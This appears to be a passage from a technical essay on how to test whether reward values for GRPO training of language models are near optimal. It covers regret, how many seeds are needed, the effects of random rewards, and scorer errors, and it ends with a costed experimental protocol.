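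GRPO should be less vulnerable than PPO to changes in the reward during training. PPO's value network has to relearn its predictions when the reward changes, a problem PopArt solves for changes of scale and offset. GRPO calculates its baseline from the current group, so the baseline always matches the current reward.

A fixed reward can have different effects over a training run, since the same partial credit can encourage partly correct answers early on and discourage them later. Changing the reward at the right time can help, as it did when Bottman and Oblomkov reduced generous rewards on logic problems.

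## What it would take to show that a reward scale is near optimal

Researchers have to judge how close reward values are to the best available, whether the values come from a hand-written recipe, a search or a learned schedule. No experiment can try every possible reward, so they can only test a choice against a fixed list of alternatives.

Let $C$ be that list, and let $F_k(r)$ be the expected score on task family $k$ of a model trained with reward values $r$, averaged over seeds. The regret of $r$ on that family is the score it gives up compared with the best candidate:

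$$\text{regret}_k(r) = \max_{r' \in C} F_k(r') - F_k(r)$$

A choice is near optimal if its regret is below a stated tolerance, such as 1 or 2 accuracy points. The claim holds only for the declared list, measure, task mix, starting model, algorithm and training budget. Under GRPO with three outcomes, scale and offset cancel, so the list needs to vary only the partial-credit ratio u.

With several task families, average regret and worst-task regret can favor different choices. The numbers in this example are invented.

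| u | Regret on A | Regret on B | Regret on C | Regret on D | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6.75 | 9 |

A ratio of 0.1 is best on average but loses 8 points on family D, so it would suit a developer who mostly cares about tasks like A, B and C. A developer who wants to limit the loss on every family would choose 0.3, which never loses more than 3 points. Because the choice depends on the criterion, someone who picks the criterion after seeing the table can justify either ratio.

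Showing that a reward scale is near optimal also requires an upper bound on its regret. The lack of a significant difference isn't enough, because an experiment with too few runs can miss a real one. Ahmadi and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among their five largest reward combinations. But their tests compared one trained model per combination, question by question, so they accounted for chance variation in the test questions but not in training. A confidence interval for the regret, based on repeated training runs, would show near-optimality if it lay entirely below the tolerance.

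### The number of runs

Verma gives the standard formula for the number of runs per setting needed to detect a true gap of $\Delta$ between two settings:

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the final score when only the seed changes. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the gap, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 and $z_\beta$ is 0.84, so $n$ is about $15.7\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run as $\sigma$, since it doesn't measure variation between seeds.

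Ahmadi and colleagues trained their best combination with three seeds and got an accuracy of 64.6% with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. At that spread, detecting a 1-point gap takes about 45 runs per setting, and a 3-point gap takes about 5. (With so few runs the formula is slightly optimistic, because it treats $\sigma$ as known.)

Jayadas and colleagues paid about $120 to $140 in rented computing for each full-epoch run of their small search agent. At those prices, testing five values of u on four task families with 45 seeds each would take 900 runs and cost about $108,000 to $126,000. This total is only a rough guide because the spread and the price come from two studies with different models and tasks. In Ahmadi and colleagues' setup, at 48 minutes a run, 900 runs would take 30 days on one consumer GPU. For a large model, the cost would be far higher.

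Even 45 runs may be too few. Comparing one value of u with each of the four others takes four tests, any of which could show a false difference by chance, and the usual correction for that raises the requirement to about 64. The estimated spread of 1.7 points is also very uncertain, because it comes from only three runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true spread runs from 0.9 to 10.7 points, so the requirement before the correction could be anywhere from 12 to 1,800 runs per setting.

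### How much seeds matter

The measured spread between repeated runs differs widely between projects. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, the standard deviation over three seeds was about 0.5 points or less at 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion. *SD-Search* (2026) reported 0.8 points over five seeds for a 3-billion-parameter search agent, averaged over all its tests. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek three times with the same settings, and accuracy varied over a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than the effect of any change to the data or the recipe in that study.

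| Setting | Standard deviation, points | Runs per setting to detect a 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Code, 32B | 0.5 | 4 |
| Search, 3B | 0.8 | 10 |
| Code, 7B | 0.7–1.0 | 8–16 |
| Grade-school mathematics, 3B | 1.7 | 45 |
| Search, 0.8B, by reward | 1.5–2.7 | 35–114 |
| Reasoning in Greek, 35B | 4.4 | 304 |
| Verma's runs | 5 | 392 |

Model size doesn't explain these differences, since two models of similar size are near opposite ends of the table. A project therefore has to measure its own spread before planning a comparison. The spread also depends on the metric. In the Greek runs, all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, so a claim about the language of the reasoning would need far fewer runs than a claim about accuracy.

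Part of the variation in a score comes from the evaluation. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed used to sample answers. Accuracy on single attempts had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. The variation is greatest on small tests, where one question can shift the score by 2.5 to 3.3 points.

Evaluation noise is comparatively cheap to reduce, because sampling more answers costs much less than training another model. If each model takes the test $m$ times, the variance of its average score is

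$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{m}$$

With a training spread of 1.7 points and an evaluation spread of 5, a 1-point gap would require about 437 runs per setting if each model were evaluated once. Averaging 32 evaluations per model reduces that to 58. More evaluations can't reduce it below 45, because the training spread alone requires that many runs.

Pairing the seeds may also help. Jayadas and colleagues used the same three seeds for every reward, so the three runs at each seed saw the training questions in the same order. If a lucky order helps every reward equally, it cancels out of the difference between them. With a correlation of 0.5 between paired runs, the number of runs needed falls by half. In their data, pairing reduced the spread of the difference from exact match by about a third for one of the F1 rewards and hardly at all for the other.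 Three seeds are too few to tell which is typical. Runs with different rewards soon produce different models and rollouts, which probably limits the benefit.

Average regret is cheaper to measure than worst-task regret. If seed noise is independent across four task families, their average has a quarter of the variance of a single family, so 12 seeds per family are enough to detect a 1-point gap in the average. The illustration would then need 240 runs instead of 900, and those 240 would cost about $29,000 to $34,000. A claim about the worst task still needs the full number of seeds on every task.

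### Picking the best of many

Suppose 50 reward functions all have the same true effect, and each trains one model. With a seed spread of 1.7 points, the best of the 50 is expected to score about 3.8 points above their average through luck alone. With five reward functions, the expected lead is 2 points. The winner's score therefore overstates its quality more when a search tries more candidates.

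In the search by Ahmadi and colleagues, the accuracies of the top four individual rewards span about 1.1 points, which is less than one standard deviation between seeds. The results are enough to conclude that these four beat the base rewards, but not to rank the four against each other. The search also ranked the rewards on the test questions, so the top rewards may suit those questions in particular.

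Testing the winner on new questions removes only the second kind of luck. A model that did well because of a lucky seed is still a better model, so it will also do better on new questions. To find out whether the reward was responsible, researchers have to train with it again under new seeds. Metoyer did this in the grid games, and the apparent winners lost their lead.

Selecting among checkpoints has a similar effect within a run. Jayadas and colleagues report each score as the best of roughly 18 to 31 checkpoints. This gives a larger boost to a reward whose scores fluctuate more between checkpoints, even if its typical checkpoint is no better. The boost can be large when the test is small. Verma chose a checkpoint that scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two question sets, with about 36 questions from each. On 500 questions per set, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%.

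Selection also distorts the estimate of regret, because the formula compares each choice with the best observed candidate. If five values of u are equally good and each gets five seeds, the highest of the five average scores will be about 0.9 points above their mean by chance. A typical candidate will then seem to have a regret of about 0.9 points when its true regret is zero. Taking the worst result over several tasks exaggerates regret further.

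The same data are stronger evidence for a hypothesis that was named in advance. If the choice of reward had no effect, the probability that exact match would come last of the three rewards at all three seeds is 1/27, or 3.7%. The probability that the same reward, whichever it was, would come last at all three seeds is 3/27, or 11%. Jayadas and colleagues can argue for the smaller figure because they designed the experiment to test exact match, although they hadn't registered a prediction that it would lose.

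### Two tasks that need different ratios

More runs can't help if no single choice suits every task. The thresholds that Bottman and Oblomkov found for honest verdicts give an example. With a reward of $b$ for a claim that no checker can confirm, $r$ for a verdict with valid evidence and a success rate of $p$, the ratio $pr/b$ should lie above a floor of 1 and, on code, below a predicted ceiling of roughly 2.2. The acceptable range is therefore

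$$\frac{1}{p} < \frac{r}{b} < \frac{2.2}{p}$$

$r/b$ has to be between 1.25 and 2.75 for a task with $p = 0.8$, and between 3.3 and 7.3 for a task with $p = 0.3$. These ranges don't overlap, and a compromise such as 3 fails on both tasks because $pr/b$ is 2.4 on the first, above the ceiling, and 0.9 on the second, below the floor. In general, two tasks can share a ratio only if the higher success rate is less than 2.2 times the lower one.

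The floor has better support than the ceiling. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the floor in seven conditions but measured the ceiling on only two code models, and their estimate for the Datalog logic problems was near 4. If 4 applied to both tasks in the example, any $r/b$ between 3.3 and 5 would suit both. Also, none of their models had a success rate as low as 0.3 before training. The example shows how a conflict could arise, but whether one does in a real task mix depends on the ceiling, which nobody has measured for most tasks.

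Developers could avoid the conflict by giving each task its own reward values. GRPO compares only rollouts for the same prompt, so it doesn't require two tasks to use the same u. Regret measures the loss from sharing a value, because it compares each task with the best candidate for that task. In the opening table, the best shared value has an average regret of 2 points, which only task-specific values could remove. Developers would still need to test those values on the mixture, because the tasks share the model's parameters and training on one can change the success rate on another.

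### Other settings and the length of training

A comparison of reward values at a single learning rate partly tests which reward suits that learning rate. Without standard-deviation normalization, the reward scale interacts with the learning rate and β. Even with normalization, u can change the size of the updates because partial credit leaves fewer groups without a gradient. A learning rate that works well for a binary reward may therefore be too high for a graded one.

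Testing every value of u at three learning rates and two values of β would increase the number of runs from 900 to 5,400. Researchers can reduce this number by giving every candidate, including the binary baseline, the same few tuning runs and then training each with new seeds at its best settings. In the hyperparameter search described earlier, better settings raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 3.8 points without any change to the rewards. That gain is larger than most of the measured differences between reward designs, so a tuned new reward can easily outperform an untuned baseline even if the reward itself is no better.

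The best values also change as the model improves. If $p$ rises from 0.3 to 0.8 during a run, the acceptable range for $r/b$ moves from 3.3–7.3 to 1.25–2.75, assuming the same ceiling throughout. These ranges don't overlap, so any constant ratio would be wrong for part of the run. The candidates should therefore include at least one schedule, such as Bottman and Oblomkov's generous reward followed by a cut, because an experiment that compares only constant values could miss a better schedule.

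For the same reason, a ranking applies only to the training length at which it was measured. In Jayadas and colleagues' experiment, exact match came last at all three seeds over the first 180 steps, but at only two of the three when each seed's runs were compared at full length. Their best run was still improving when the money ran out. In a comparison of training methods that Verma describes, one method had the highest validation accuracy at step 40, while another reached the highest training reward over 100 steps. Researchers who fix the step count and the measure beforehand can't choose between such results afterwards.

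### Gains from random rewards

A large improvement during training can have little to do with the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several rewards, including one that gave each answer 1 or 0 at random. They measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Gain on MATH-500, points |
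|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

On Llama and OLMo models, random and wrong rewards mostly left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Shao and colleagues suggest that training reinforced Qwen's existing habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning. The share of Qwen's answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without.

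Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reply that the algorithm causes the change. A random reward has the same expected value for every answer, so the true policy gradient is zero on average and accuracy should stay flat. It did in their experiments with RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the policy gradient more closely. With GRPO, accuracy rose under one seed and fell under another. They also tested GRPO with two equally good actions, and the policy drifted toward the one that was more likely at the start. Clipping and normalization can therefore move a model in a direction that doesn't come from the reward.

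Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the gains to the benchmark instead. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model could do this. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adjusting to a chat template that had lowered its starting score.

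Contamination probably isn't the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to be a useful learning signal by itself. Clipping makes the model's outputs more predictable, but the paper found that this alone doesn't guarantee better accuracy. These explanations can all be partly right, since the studies used different models and settings.

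Improvement over the starting model is a poor measure for comparing reward values. On this model and benchmark, a random reward produced about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, and the remaining 7.7 points depended on the reward being correct. A run with random rewards is a useful control if it is repeated with several seeds. Results are also stronger evidence if they come from problems written after the model's training data was collected, and from more than one model family.

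### How the scorer affects the ranking

The program that scores the final models can also change the result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, describes an audit that gave four configurations of common mathematics checkers the same set of rewritten answers. Every rewrite was mathematically identical to the reference, but the checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the configuration. A reward that happens to teach a model notation that one checker accepts more often would look better under that checker.

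The effect depends on how much room the test leaves for improvement. In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, Fetanat (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with five reward designs and scored the same saved answers in several ways. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 32 answers passed. On mathematics, gains were 28 to 33 points under all five scorers, and the scorers' estimates for any one model differed by at most 1.1 points.

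On code, two language model judges both scored the starting model above 95%. The three trained models scored 0.24 to 1.43 points higher, a gain of one to six problems out of 421. The stronger judge ranked both models trained on its own verdicts above the model trained on the weaker judge's verdicts, but the weaker judge ranked that model above one of the other two. With differences this small, the reversal could be chance, but a paper that used only one judge would have reported a clear order.

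A scoring error can also look like a real result. Fetanat found that the study's code scorer had never run some of the tests, and that several analysis scripts counted a program as fully correct if it passed more than half of them. The second error would bias a comparison of partial-credit ratios toward rewards that teach a model to pass most tests instead of all of them. Fetanat withheld the affected results.

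A comparison of reward values should test every candidate in the generation mode that people will use, because the mode can change whether a trained model scores above or below its starting model. Verma evaluated a trained 14-billion-parameter model that scored 16.7 points above its starting model when it always chose the most probable token, but 23.6 points below with its thinking mode switched on.

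### A feasible protocol

An academic group could do a useful test with a few hundred short training runs. Before training, the researchers would write down the model, the algorithm, the number of steps, the scorer, the definition of a partly correct answer, the tolerance and the candidates. The candidates could be u = 0 (the binary baseline), 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, plus a schedule that starts at 0.5 and switches to 0 once the success rate passes a stated level.

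The researchers would then choose six task families with widely different starting success rates and set two aside. They would choose the reward values using only the other four, and at the end train on the two held-out families to see whether a chosen value carries over.

| Stage | Runs | Cost at $120–$140 a run |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning: 5 candidates, 3 learning rates, 4 families | 60 | $7,200–$8,400 |
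| Screening: 5 candidates, 4 families, 5 paired seeds | 100 | $12,000–$14,000 |
| Random-reward control: 4 families, 3 seeds | 12 | $1,440–$1,680 |
| Final test: 3 candidates, 6 families, 12 new paired seeds | 216 | $25,920–$30,240 |
| Total | 388 | $46,560–$54,320 |

Every candidate, including the binary baseline, gets the same number of tuning runs and keeps the learning rate with the best average score. Screening can detect gaps of about 3 points on each family, which is enough to drop the clearly worse candidates. The baseline and the two best alternatives go on to the final test, which uses only new runs so that luck in the earlier stages can't inflate the final scores. Each run's score comes from its last checkpoint, and each model is tested many times.

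With a seed spread of 1.7 points, the final test could detect a gap of about 2 points on a single family and 0.8 points on the average of all six, before any gain from pairing. If two candidates scored the same on a family, the 95% interval for their difference would be about ±1.4 points, which is narrow enough to support a tolerance of 2 points. A claim about all six families at once would need somewhat wider intervals. The evidence on candidates dropped after screening is weaker because it comes from only five seeds.

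If the interval for the binary baseline's regret stays below the tolerance on all six families, developers with a similar model and similar tasks can keep rewards of 1 and 0 and use their compute elsewhere. If a graded reward does better on some families and worse on others, the next experiment should give each family its own u and compare that with the best shared value, again with new seeds.
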